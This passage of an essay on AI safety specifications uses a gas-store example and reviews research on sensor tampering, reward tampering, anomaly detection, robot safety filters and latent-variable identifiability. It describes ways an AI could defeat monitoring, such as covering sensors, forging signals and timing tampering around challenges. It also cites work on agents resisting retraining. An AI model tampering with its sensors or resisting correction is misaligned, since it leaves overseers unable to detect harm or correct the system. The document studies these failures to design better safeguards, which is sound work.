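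The calculation fails if the AI can find out how the coin landed. For example, if it can hear the canister click, it can leave the sensor covered and send a fake signal after each click. The box also has to be outside the AI's control. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's scheme, an honest actuator injects the secret signal, but in the gas store the AI itself carries out the actions.

Even with a secret coin, an AI that knows when the challenges occur can uncover the sensor for each one and cover it again afterwards. Random timing makes this harder, but detection may still be slow. An AI that covers the sensor a tenth of the time, at moments unrelated to the challenges, has a 5% chance of failing each one, because the challenge has to fall in a covered period and the coin has to land heads. It would get through 20 challenges about 36% of the time, and 100 about 0.6% of the time. The AI could also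 fit a filter that lets the tracer through and blocks the dangerous gas, or put up a screen between the valve and the sensor if the box releases its tracer on the sensor's side. To rule this out, the operators need a challenge that reaches the sensor the same way as a real leak. The most faithful challenge would be a small leak of the real gas, which may be unacceptable.

### Training software to detect tampering

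Training a model to recognise sensor tampering is an alternative to protecting the sensor. In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four text datasets to test this approach. Each example describes some actions and includes several yes-or-no measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred.

In one dataset, short programs put a diamond in a virtual vault, and a "robber" and a "protector" then alter the vault. The measurements are the greatest shine and hardness of anything in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one case of tampering, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector's code makes the vault report the right shine and description. In another dataset, GPT-4 writes stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may try to deceive its auditor.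 Of the other two datasets, one concerns modified texts and the other concerns programs that pass their test cases but may still be wrong.

The researchers trained their detectors on "trusted" examples, where the measurements always match the truth, and on harder "untrusted" examples, where they sometimes don't. They withheld the true answers for the untrusted examples from the detectors. Among examples where every measurement was favourable, the detectors had to separate *real positives*, where the outcome occurred, from *fake positives*, where it did not. A detector's score was the probability that it would rank a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

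One of the more successful methods used the fact that tampering sometimes fails. It first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to separate cases where the measurements conflict from trusted cases where they agree. The hope was that successful tampering, which leaves no conflict in the measurements, would still resemble failed tampering in these activations.

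Several methods beat the simplest baselines on the diamond programs and the stories. The paper's results section reports that these methods fell well short of a classifier trained on the true answers, but its discussion describes them as "almost matching" it. On the modified texts, the best method beat the baselines but still fell short of that classifier. No method beat the simplest baselines on the test-case programs. Roger and colleagues note that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in these last two datasets, which may make the datasets less realistic.

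Later work on a related problem also had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They trained detectors on easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could identify when a model was using the faulty rule on hard questions. No detector worked across all models and tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, average scores on tasks other than arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

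Some earlier success on this task probably came from detectors recognizing names, since the original data used only one name for correct answers and one for faulty ones. Detection usually became harder when Johnston and colleagues used many names. EleutherAI, the non-profit group behind this work, had earlier reported in *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that methods designed to capture how a model reached its answer did not consistently beat methods that looked only at activations.

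These detectors are still far from able to repair a safety specification. The operators might change their specification to "an alarm or a tampering flag in at most 1% of shifts". A properly serviced store already has an alarm in 0.495% of shifts, so false flags can add only about 0.5%. A detector with a good ranking score can easily exceed that. Roger and colleagues also used fixed examples, so their study did not search for tampering that their detectors would miss. Once engineers select policies that raise few flags, a policy can satisfy the detector, like any other instrument, without preventing the harm.

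### Does tampering always leave a difference to find?

A detector that inspects the internals of a predictive model can succeed only if tampering makes some difference to those internals. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a machine learning system that very accurately predicts what the cameras in a diamond's vault will record. The system might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will remain in the vault, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC asks whether an efficient procedure can always distinguish two such mechanisms when they lead to the same prediction.

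ARC's hardest example is the Fermat test, which both primes and Carmichael numbers pass. The Rabin–Miller test can separate them. If *n* is prime, a number's square leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n* only if the number itself leaves remainder 1 or −1. The Rabin–Miller test looks for exceptions by repeatedly halving the exponent in the Fermat test. For the Carmichael number 561, 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave remainder 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² also leaves remainder 1, 561 can't be prime.

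An efficient test can distinguish the two mechanisms in this example, but ARC sees no obvious way to derive it automatically from the Fermat test. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they found a better one in the 1970s. Training might similarly produce a model that predicts camera images very well without giving anyone a way to tell which predictions depend on tampering.

ARC's author knows of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that known methods can't distinguish efficiently. But he puts only about a 20% chance on some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" being both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Such a version would be a striking claim about every possible computation, and the failure to find counterexamples is weak evidence for it while nobody can define "distinct mechanisms" precisely.

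If the claim is false for the AI systems that matter, better interpretability tools won't solve the problem, because no efficient test will exist. But ARC is looking for a method that works in the worst case, and a detector that falls short of that might still catch most of the tampering that arises in practice. The other repairs depend much less on whether the claim is true. For example, if opening a sensor's case erases its signing key, the missing signature reveals the intrusion regardless of what happens inside a predictive model.

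### Limits on something simpler than the harm

A limit on sound pressure protects a concert audience's hearing without any theory of music. It may rule out some loud passages that would have hurt nobody, but the organisers can accept that. The limit works because staying below it is sufficient for safety, so the measurement does not have to distinguish harmful sounds from harmless ones.

The gas store could have a similar limit on how much it holds. Suppose the room has a volume of 1,000 cubic metres and the gas is dangerous above a concentration of 0.1%. If the store never holds more than one cubic metre of gas, measured at room pressure, the concentration would not exceed 0.1% even if all the gas escaped and mixed evenly with the air. Someone next to the valve might breathe a higher concentration before the gas spread, so the engineers would need a model of how it spreads and probably a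 lower limit, but they would not need to detect leaks.

Such a limit closes the gap between the measurement and the harm, but an AI that can tamper with the scales can still overfill the tanks. The operators would do better to install tanks that can't hold more than the limit, just as a concert hall can use an amplifier too weak to damage anyone's hearing.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest several limits of this sort on AI systems themselves. For example, hardware could block an AI from running outside a permitted area or after an expiry date, or could stop working unless it kept receiving digital tokens from a regulator. These conditions are much easier to specify than "don't harm humans". They limit where and for how long an AI can act, but it could still do a great deal of harm inside the permitted area before the expiry date.

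A conservative limit is most useful when the harm has to pass through a measurable quantity with a known safe range, and the system can still do its job within that range. Noise, heat, radiation, speed and stored chemicals often meet these conditions. A DNA synthesizer that produced only sequences from an approved list would be safe if the list were right, but researchers could not use it to make anything new. For medical diagnosis there may be no useful limit at all, because a system that never recommends treatment also harms patients. Manipulation is difficult to limit because the same words can inform one person and mislead another, so a limit on words that guaranteed safety would rule out most conversation.

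### Does "the sensor is intact" bring back a latent variable?

Apart from some conservative limits, all these repairs depend on conditions that the original record does not show. Redundant alarms work only if no tarpaulin covers both of them, and signed readings work only if no bag covers the case. The tracer test works only if the coin stays secret and the tracer reaches the sensor as a leak would. Operators can add an instrument to check any of these conditions, but then they must assume that the new instrument is intact. Critics of observation-based specifications can therefore argue that better measurement only hides the latent variable.

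The argument is right about how the specification is connected to safety, but the specification itself can still be written over observations. "A signed reading with no alarm in at least 99% of shifts" refers only to records. As with the plain alarm limit, the latent variable is needed only to argue that a store meeting the specification rarely leaks.

If the operators simply assume that the sensor stays uncovered, a verifier that accepts the assumption won't check whether the AI covers it. They can instead make it part of the specification, by requiring both P(alarm) ≤ 0.01 and P(covered) ≤ 0.001. An uncovered sensor detects 99% of leaks, so

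P(leak) ≤ P(alarm) / 0.99 + P(covered)

which comes to about 1.11%. This is a real guarantee within the world model, and it rules out the policy of covering the sensor. But the specification is now latent-based, because nothing records whether the sensor is covered.

This approach achieves little in the gas store, because "leak" is no harder to define than "covered", and the operators could have written P(leak) ≤ 0.01 in the first place. It is more useful when the harm is hard to define and the instrument is simple. Defining "the patient is getting better" takes a great deal of medical knowledge, but a person can easily write "nobody has swapped the blood sample" into the model, and a colleague can check it.

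Intactness is harder to define when the AI can interfere with the instrument in many ways. "Covered" leaves out forged signals, altered logs and screens in front of the valve, and a list of known tricks omits any that nobody has thought of. Intactness is even harder to define when the instrument is a person. A human rater is intact only if they have not been deceived, pressured or manipulated, and that condition is about as hard to define as many of the harms the rater's labels were supposed to detect.

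## What does a specification over latent variables gain, in argument and in experiments?

The operators of the gas store don't need to define an intact sensor if they adopt their other candidate specification, which allows a leak in at most 1% of shifts. The verifier can check a single shift using only the transition rule, not the sensor's readings, so covering the sensor fails the specification just as doing nothing does.

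The specification can therefore distinguish a leak that the AI prevented from one that it hid, even if the modellers never considered the trick used to hide it. For example, modellers who never thought of the tarpaulin would still give "tidy the store" a 30% chance of a leak, because nobody has serviced the valve.

Over several shifts the observation rule matters again, because the AI chooses its later actions based on its records. If its policy is to service the valve only after an alarm, covering the sensor means it never services the valve. Leaks then become more common and count against the leak limit, so tampering cannot help the AI meet the limit and may make it harder to meet.

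### What people care about is rarely a reading

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are functions of latent variables in people's models of the world. People care about strangers they will never meet, so their values depend on facts they will never learn. More data of the same kind would not always help, because people also care about differences between things that look alike, such as a real smile and a grimace.

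In Wentworth's example, an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide, but hardly any of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. They rank a world lower only when pictures of news broadcasts show mass graves. The AI may then learn that people want mass graves kept out of the news. The person's ranking is an observation, and it fails in the same way as the gas alarm.

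If the AI asked people to rank its actions instead of pictures, they couldn't work out all the effects of an action, and some actions wouldn't fit their model of the world at all. Wentworth suggests the example of genetic engineering, which a premodern thinker might have been unable to fit into their model.

This is a good argument that people do not value observations for their own sake. It is a weaker argument about what a specification should mention, because a specification can protect something without naming it. For example, a limit on sound pressure protects hearing.

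It also exposes a difficulty for latent-based specifications. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. If an AI adopts the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes. If it uses a better model, the variable the person cares about may not exist there. The problem causes little trouble for "leak", since any competent model of gas will have a variable that matches what the operators mean, but it is harder for variables that an AI has added to a model.

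### Computing utility from a learned model

Ring and Orseau argued that an agent whose goal is a function of its observations will use a delusion box to control them. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied with an agent that infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then computes its utility from the state of that model.

After a history *h*, the agent picks the model *q* that maximises P(*h* | *q*) ρ(*q*), where ρ gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. The utility of the history is

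*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

where the sum runs over every possible history *z* of the model's internal states. In the gas store, *z* would list the shifts in which gas leaked, and the sum would weight each possible list by its probability given the record.

Hibbard describes an environment with three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the old value of *s*, and *v* takes the old value of *r*. The new *s* is true if exactly one of the old *r* and *v* was true, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. The agent sees *s* and *v* but not *r*. It can also switch on a delusion box that replaces both readings with values of its choice. The agent earns a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed".

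With the box off, the two readings usually follow a seven-step cycle. Two on–off variables have only four combinations, so the agent needs a third variable to explain the cycle. If the agent switches the box on briefly and then off again, the cycle usually resumes as if nothing had happened, so some hidden variable must have tracked the position in the cycle. A model that explains this behavior has to separate the readings from the state of the environment.

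Once the agent has such a model, turning the box on lowers its expected utility, because the agent can't see when *s* comes out wrong and its guesses about *r* get worse. Hibbard's other example gives the same result for a variable that the agent observes directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. With the box off, the agent is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average utility of 0.875. With the box on, the average drops to 0.5.

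Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. Both also reward correct guesses, so accurate readings pay directly. An AI that is rewarded for preventing leaks gets nothing for merely knowing about them. But it can't expect to gain by covering the sensor either, as long as its model is correct. Suppose the AI neglects the valve:

| Sensor | Record | How often | Probability of a leak, given the record |
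|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | Alarm | 29.7% | 100% |
| Uncovered | Silence | 70.3% | 0.43% |
| Covered | Silence | 100% | 30% |

The probability of a leak averages 30% with the sensor uncovered and is 30% with it covered. The cover only stops the AI from finding out which shifts had leaks.

This calculation depends on the AI knowing that it covered the sensor. Someone who read the silent log without knowing about the cover would put the probability of a leak at 0.43%. Hibbard therefore insists that the utility function must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. He notes that his argument does not hold in a deterministic environment. An agent that has learned an accurate model of such an environment no longer needs observations to predict what will happen, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep its sensors working.

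*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the more general claim that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world, and not on how it has distorted its own observations. According to a footnote, Hibbard regards his own utility functions as different in spirit from the ones described here. The paper distinguishes self-delusion from a subtler failure, in which an agent that is still learning its utility function shifts the evidence towards one that is easier to satisfy. If the operators use labelled examples to teach the AI what counts as a leak, the AI may have an incentive to tamper with the labels even when it has none to tamper with the alarm.

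### Rewards that depend on beliefs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues examine Hibbard's idea with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Even when such a path exists, the agent may not have that reason, so the diagrams can only rule reasons out.

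They write an observation as *O* = O(*S*; Θ), where *S* is the state of the world and Θ describes how task-relevant features appear in the observation. Some changes in Θ are harmless, as when a robot turns its head. An agent tampers when it pushes Θ outside the range the designers intended. With an ordinary reward, the agent's action can affect the reward through Θ and the observation, so tampering may be worthwhile.

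In their illustration, an agent on a grid earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, which they compare to taping pictures to a camera lens. A belief-based reward function receives the agent's *belief state*, a summary of what the agent has inferred about the world, instead of the raw observation. The agent saw the real diamonds before it tampered with its view, and it can remove the fakes later. A model trained to predict later observations will therefore do better if it keeps track of the real diamonds, and a reward based on the model's beliefs can ignore the fakes.

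Everitt and colleagues point out that different models can encode the same belief differently. One model might represent 90% confidence in a diamond as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). Unless someone updated the reward function, it would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes such changes into account may try to preserve its current model, and so resist further training. They show that an agent has no reason to interfere with its model if it plans as though it will always use the current one, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

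Even then, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can steer towards beliefs that it misinterprets. The observations also have to reveal progress on the task at least sometimes, because a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises. For the same reason, a reward based on the whole history could capture anything that a belief-based reward can. The advantage of using beliefs is convenience, since the agent has already interpreted the long history.

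This limits what a latent variable can do once the AI is running. Suppose a monitor shuts the gas store whenever the estimated probability of a leak, given the record of actions and observations, exceeds 1%. The monitor's rule mentions leaks, but its output depends only on that record, so it responds the same way to a silent leak and a silent safe shift. It still improves on the alarm limit because the model accounts for how covering the sensor affects the evidence. A verifier that works from the transition rule doesn't have this limitation, because it checks the policy before any record exists.

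### What the model has to get right

The leak specification relies on the 30% figure in the transition rule. The gas store example includes that figure, but real modellers have to find it themselves, and they can go wrong in at least three ways.

The model may lack the variable that the specification refers to. In Hibbard's scheme, designers describe what they want, for example "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent looks for a match in its learned model. It may find no match, or several. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something needed to choose a safe action. Some world models learn only what helps them predict rewards and plan. If the gas store's model had to predict only sales, and leaks were too small to affect sales, nothing in its training would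 favour a variable for leaks.

A model that has the variable may predict it wrongly under the actions that matter. Imagine that decorators used to cover the sensor, but only in shifts when someone had just serviced the valve. The old records would show leaks in 0.5% of covered shifts, and a model that applied this figure to all covered shifts would rate covering the sensor as safe. Such errors are more likely to affect the choice when an AI searches through many options. Suppose a hundred maintenance routines all cause leaks in 2% of shifts, and the operators test each one for 200 shifts with a reliable gas meter. By chance, nearly a quarter of the routines will show two leaks or fewer and appear to meet the 1% limit. An AI that picks the routine with the lowest estimate will pick one of these. Wang and colleagues describe the same danger in planning, where optimisation can favour actions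 whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

The prediction may also depend on the doctored reading. A program that learned about leaks while the sensor always worked could learn to infer from a silent alarm that there is no leak. If it still does this when the sensor is covered, it will put the probability of a leak at 0.43%. Covering the sensor will then meet the 1% limit, so the specification will behave like one over the alarm even though it refers to leaks.

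### Robots that avoid failures in a learned latent space

Roboticists have tested specifications over learned latent states on real machines. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. It is easy to recognise a spill in a picture but very hard to write equations for a soft bag full of sweets. Their "latent safety filter" works in five steps:

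1. An encoder network turns camera images and the positions of the robot's joints into a list of numbers *z*, the latent state.
2. A transition network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Both networks learn from recordings, without access to the true positions of objects.
3. People label images as safe or failed. A small classifier ℓ learns to output a positive number for safe latent states and a negative number for failures.
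4. The engineers estimate which states lead to failure, using a value function *V*.
5. Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If *V* at that state is at or below a small positive threshold, the filter replaces the action with the safest one it knows.

The value function comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an established method in control theory. It satisfies

*V*(*z*) = min { ℓ(*z*), max over actions of E[*V*(*z*′)] }

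where *z*′ is the next latent state. Without randomness, *V*(*z*) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The latent state is too large for an exact solution, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated *V* with reinforcement learning inside the world model, which spared the robot further spills during this stage.

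The first experiment used a simulated car that had to steer around a round obstacle, because the right answer could be computed for this case. The filter received only an image and the car's heading, yet it classified states as safe or unsafe nearly as well as a filter with access to the true state. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 when perfect, was 0.984, compared with 0.987 for the other filter. From 250 starting points where a crash was avoidable, the image-based filter avoided it in 240 and the filter with the true state in 246. When the world model was trained on recordings with no right turns, the image-based filter classified a crash as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could prevent it.

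The next task was a simulated arm lifting a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recording, the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The comparison covered 50 starting positions:

| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
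|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a penalty for toppling | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Same policy with a risk-based filter, looser threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Same policy with a risk-based filter, stricter threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Same policy with the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent safety filter did best on every measure, but the arm still toppled a block in one run out of five.

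For the Skittles experiment, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs with a real arm, including 150 with deliberate spills. They trained a policy on demonstrations in which a hidden seal kept the Skittles in the bag, so the policy learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and 3 of those 4 spills were of a single Skittle. The filter also did not interfere with a competent policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

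The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and have contents of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags well enough but the transition network could not predict how they would move. They claim no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine. Even a perfect solution would show only that the robot avoids failure as its world model represents it.

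In these experiments, the classifier captured a condition that nobody could write down, and the value function detected danger well before it would have shown on camera. But the robot computes its latent state from past observations and actions, so the filter, like the gas store's monitor, can miss a danger that those observations don't reveal. This mattered little with the Skittles, because a spill was visible on camera.

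### A hazard the camera can't see

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, asked what the same kind of filter does when its sensors don't show the hazard. They simulated a small vehicle that could drive onto a hot plate, where it would burn if it stayed too long. An infrared camera showed the vehicle's temperature at all times, but an ordinary colour camera showed a burn only after the vehicle had left the plate.

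With both cameras, the filter learned to drive the vehicle off the plate before it overheated, but with only the colour camera, it learned to keep the vehicle on the plate. Every failure in its training images appeared just after a vehicle left the plate, so staying there avoided any visible failure even though the vehicle overheated.

This is similar to covering the sensor in the gas store, even though nobody designed the vehicle to deceive anyone and it had no special means of tampering. The constraint was formally a condition on a latent state, but that state held only what could be learned from the colour images. Optimising against the constraint produced a policy that kept violations out of the record.

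Kim and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. They labelled overheating from the infrared images and compared three world models. One used only the colour camera, and another used both the colour and infrared cameras. The third took only colour images as input but was also trained to reconstruct the infrared images.

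To measure how much the images reveal about safety, they estimated *mutual information*. If *Y* is the label "safe" or "unsafe" and *X* is an image, the mutual information is

I(*Y*; *X*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)

where H measures uncertainty. Dividing by H(*Y*) gives 0 if the image says nothing about safety and 1 if it settles the matter. In the simulation, this was 0.18 for colour images and 0.91 for infrared ones. Balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe images equal weight, put them much closer together, at 0.86 and 0.98. The mutual information figures are lower bounds, which the researchers obtained by training a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output. A low figure could therefore mean that the classifier failed to find information that was there.

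A world model can fall short in estimating the present state or in predicting what comes next. Kim and colleagues tested both, giving each model five steps of history and then asking about the current state and about states up to 16 steps ahead:

| Wax task | Colour camera only | Both cameras | Colour camera, trained with infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, as a share of H(*Y*) | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
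| F1 score for the current state | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| F1 score for predicted states | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Lifted the pan | 3 of 20 trials | Reliably | 20 of 20 trials |

The colour-only filter nearly always failed to act, even though its F1 score was 0.90. The score was high partly because most of the states were safe and the model usually classified them as safe. When it predicted an unsafe state, it was wrong about 64% of the time. In an example that Kim and colleagues examined, it wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to failure, so the filter learned not to take the one action that could save the wax. An average over many states can hide an error about a single action, and a safety specification may depend on that action.

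Training with the infrared camera fixed this error although the colour images were unchanged, and the mutual information stayed low, as the researchers expected. The model had learned how heat builds up and how lifting the pan affects it, so it could infer something about the temperature from the robot's past actions. It still couldn't tell exactly when the wax was about to overheat. The filter that used both cameras acted just before the danger point, while the filter trained with infrared but run on colour alone acted over a much wider range of temperatures, usually too early.

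The gas store's operators could apply the same remedy by installing a precise gas meter for a trial period, training the model to predict its readings, and then running the store with only the alarm. The model would learn that neglecting the valve causes leaks whether or not the alarm sounds. This would work as long as the valve kept behaving as it did in the trial.

### Allowing for what the model doesn't know

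A filter can also be more cautious where its world model is unreliable. Nakamura and colleagues mention that an engineer could sample several predicted next states and use the worst, instead of averaging over them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 filter by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy that accounts for the model's uncertainty to avoid failures outside the training data. This might help in cases like the M&M's, because the robot had never handled such a stiff bag and a good measure of uncertainty could have flagged the bag as unfamiliar.

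This kind of uncertainty is less likely to help on the hot plate. The colour-only model had thousands of recordings of vehicles on the plate, and the vehicles all looked fine until they left. A model can be confident about what the camera will show but have no variable for heat, and so be unable to represent uncertainty about it.

All these tests involved small tasks with a handful of objects, and nobody was trying to defeat the filter. Wang and colleagues list attacks on world models at every stage, from the training data to later updates, so a filter in use might face attacks that these tests didn't include. Kim and colleagues also chose hazards whose visibility they could control. They knew that temperature was the missing variable and that an infrared camera would reveal it. They write that in more complex environments it is harder to tell when a latent state leaves out something that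 matters for safety, and an operator who doesn't know what is missing can't choose a sensor to detect it.

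## What does a variable that an AI added to a model refer to?

The operators of the gas store know what "leak" means because they put it into the model themselves. Suppose an AI then rebuilds the model from the store's records and adds a variable *z* that is always 0 or 1 and that no instrument records. The new model forecasts alarms much better than the old one. The operators suspect that *z* stands for a leak and are considering the specification "*z* = 1 in at most 1% of shifts".

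The better forecasts show that *z* carries useful information about the store, but they don't determine its reference, the feature of the real store that it stands for, because many other variables would have improved the forecasts by exactly as much. Some of these reverse the values of *z*. Others combine leaks with something else, or track something that only happened alongside leaks in the records.

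### Swapped values

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameter settings always give different probabilities for the observations. They use a simulated coin as an example of a model that isn't identifiable. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is at least 0. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 100. Because the results in this model depend only on the ratio μ/σ, neither more tosses nor a better learning method can reveal μ.

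The same thing happens in the gas store if the AI swaps the two values of its variable. Let *z* be 1 when gas is leaking, and let *z*′ = 1 − *z*. The new rules give *z*′ = 0 the same probability that the old rules gave *z* = 1, so every forecast of the alarm stays the same. But the specification "*z*′ = 1 in at most 1% of shifts" now requires a leak in at least 99% of shifts, so a verifier would reject servicing the valve and approve holding it open all day.

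This is easy to fix. A technician who finds one real leak can look up the model's estimate for that shift to see which value of the variable means a leak. Someone has to repeat the check after every retraining, because retraining can swap the values again.

### A limit on a mixture

A mixture is harder to notice. Let *g* be the gas level and *t* the temperature, and suppose the two are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A gas level of 3 is then three standard deviations above average. An AI could describe the store equally well with two other variables:

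*u* = *g* cos θ + *t* sin θ

*v* = *t* cos θ − *g* sin θ

This rotates the graph of *g* against *t* through an angle θ. The probability density at any point on the graph depends only on *g*² + *t*², the squared distance from the centre, and rotation doesn't change that distance. So *u* and *v* are also independent standard normal variables. If the AI adjusts the observation rule to undo the rotation, the new model gives every possible record the same probability as the old one. Statisticians have known this problem for decades as "factor rotation".

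Suppose the operators want the gas level to stay below 2, and they mistakenly write the limit over *u*. With a rotation of 30 degrees, a gas level of 3 and a temperature of −2 give

*u* = 3 × 0.866 − 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6

which passes, although the gas is well over the limit.

The operators would get little warning from ordinary records. The correlation between *u* and *g* is 0.87, and each exceeds 2 in about 2.3% of shifts. But *u* stays below 2 in nearly half of the shifts in which *g* is above 2. An AI required to meet the limit on *u* could also do so by running the air conditioning. When the gas level is 3, cooling the room to 1.2 standard deviations below its average temperature is enough.

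The trick depends on the latent variables being normally distributed. If they are independent and not normal, and the instruments record linear combinations of them, independent component analysis (ICA) can separate them. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof. Even then, the order, sign and scale of the recovered variables remain arbitrary. Real instruments also rarely combine variables linearly. For instance, a camera turns the position of a lamp into thousands of pixel values through shadows and reflections.

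### When the instruments are nonlinear

In the nonlinear case, knowing that the true factors are independent isn't enough to identify them. For example, a doctor using growth charts can describe a child by height and by weight percentile among children of the same height. The percentile is independent of height because, by definition, a tenth of the children at every height fall in the lowest tenth for weight. The doctor could instead use weight and the child's height percentile among children of the same weight. Both descriptions consist of two independent factors and reproduce the data perfectly, so independence is no reason to prefer one over the other.

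Darmois published this construction in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the result slightly in 1999. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the construction also works after almost any transformation of the data, so nearly anything can serve as one of the independent factors. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that, on the evidence of independence alone, any recorded variable could count as a hidden factor.

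Machine learning researchers met the same obstacle when training networks to find the "disentangled" factors behind images, such as an object's shape, colour and position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that whenever a model has two or more independent latent variables with a smooth joint distribution, they can be scrambled in infinitely many ways without changing that distribution. In each scrambled version, a change to any one original variable changes every new one. A learner that has only the observations can't distinguish the original model from the scrambled ones.

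They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without looking at the true factors. They leave open that the task is possible, because the proof covers arbitrary models and data, while real data may have structure that a learner can exploit if its designers build in the right assumptions.

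### What can observation recover?

One such assumption concerns time. The Darmois construction treats each observation as an independent draw, but gas levels at nine o'clock and ten o'clock are related. If gas and temperature are independent processes, then gas now must also be independent of temperature at every earlier time. A scrambled pair of variables will usually fail some of these extra conditions. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, this is enough to recover the separate components if each depends strongly enough on its own past and is sufficiently non-Gaussian. The method recovers each component only up to an unknown increasing or decreasing function, so a limit of 2 on the recovered variable might correspond to almost any gas level until someone calibrates it. Other methods rely on changes in how much the components vary. In the simplest of these models, a learner can recover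 only the square of each component, so it would confuse unusually high gas levels with unusually low ones.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a training method that does not reconstruct images. LeJEPA takes pairs of related observations, such as neighbouring frames of a video, and trains an encoder to give both similar representations. Training also pushes the representations as a whole towards independent standard normal variables. Without this second objective, the encoder could make every pair match by giving every observation the same output.

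They assume a world whose latent variables are independent standard normals, each moving from one frame to the next by

*z*′ = ρ*z* + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the frames. Any function of such variables splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The part of degree *k* has a correlation of only ρ^*k* between frames. If ρ is 0.9, for example, the linear part has a correlation of 0.9, the quadratic part 0.81 and the cubic part 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes neighbouring frames match less well, and the best possible encoder is linear. Since its outputs must also be independent standard normals, it can only be a rotation or reflection of the true latent variables. The encoder could not reach this optimum if the observations failed to determine the latent variables, as when a colour camera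 films a hot plate.

This is much better than an arbitrary scramble, but it still allows the mixture of gas and temperature. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within a broader class of worlds with independent latents and additive noise, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the latents are normal, and the normal distribution is the one under which rotations can't be detected.

A rotation does no harm for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that an AI planning with the learned variables will choose the same actions as one planning with the true variables if no rotation changes the costs. A cost that depends only on *g*² + *t*² meets this condition. For example, when the gas level is 3 and the temperature is −2, *g*² + *t*² and *u*² + *v*² are both 13. A limit on gas alone does not meet the condition, so the theorem does not cover the specification that the operators want.

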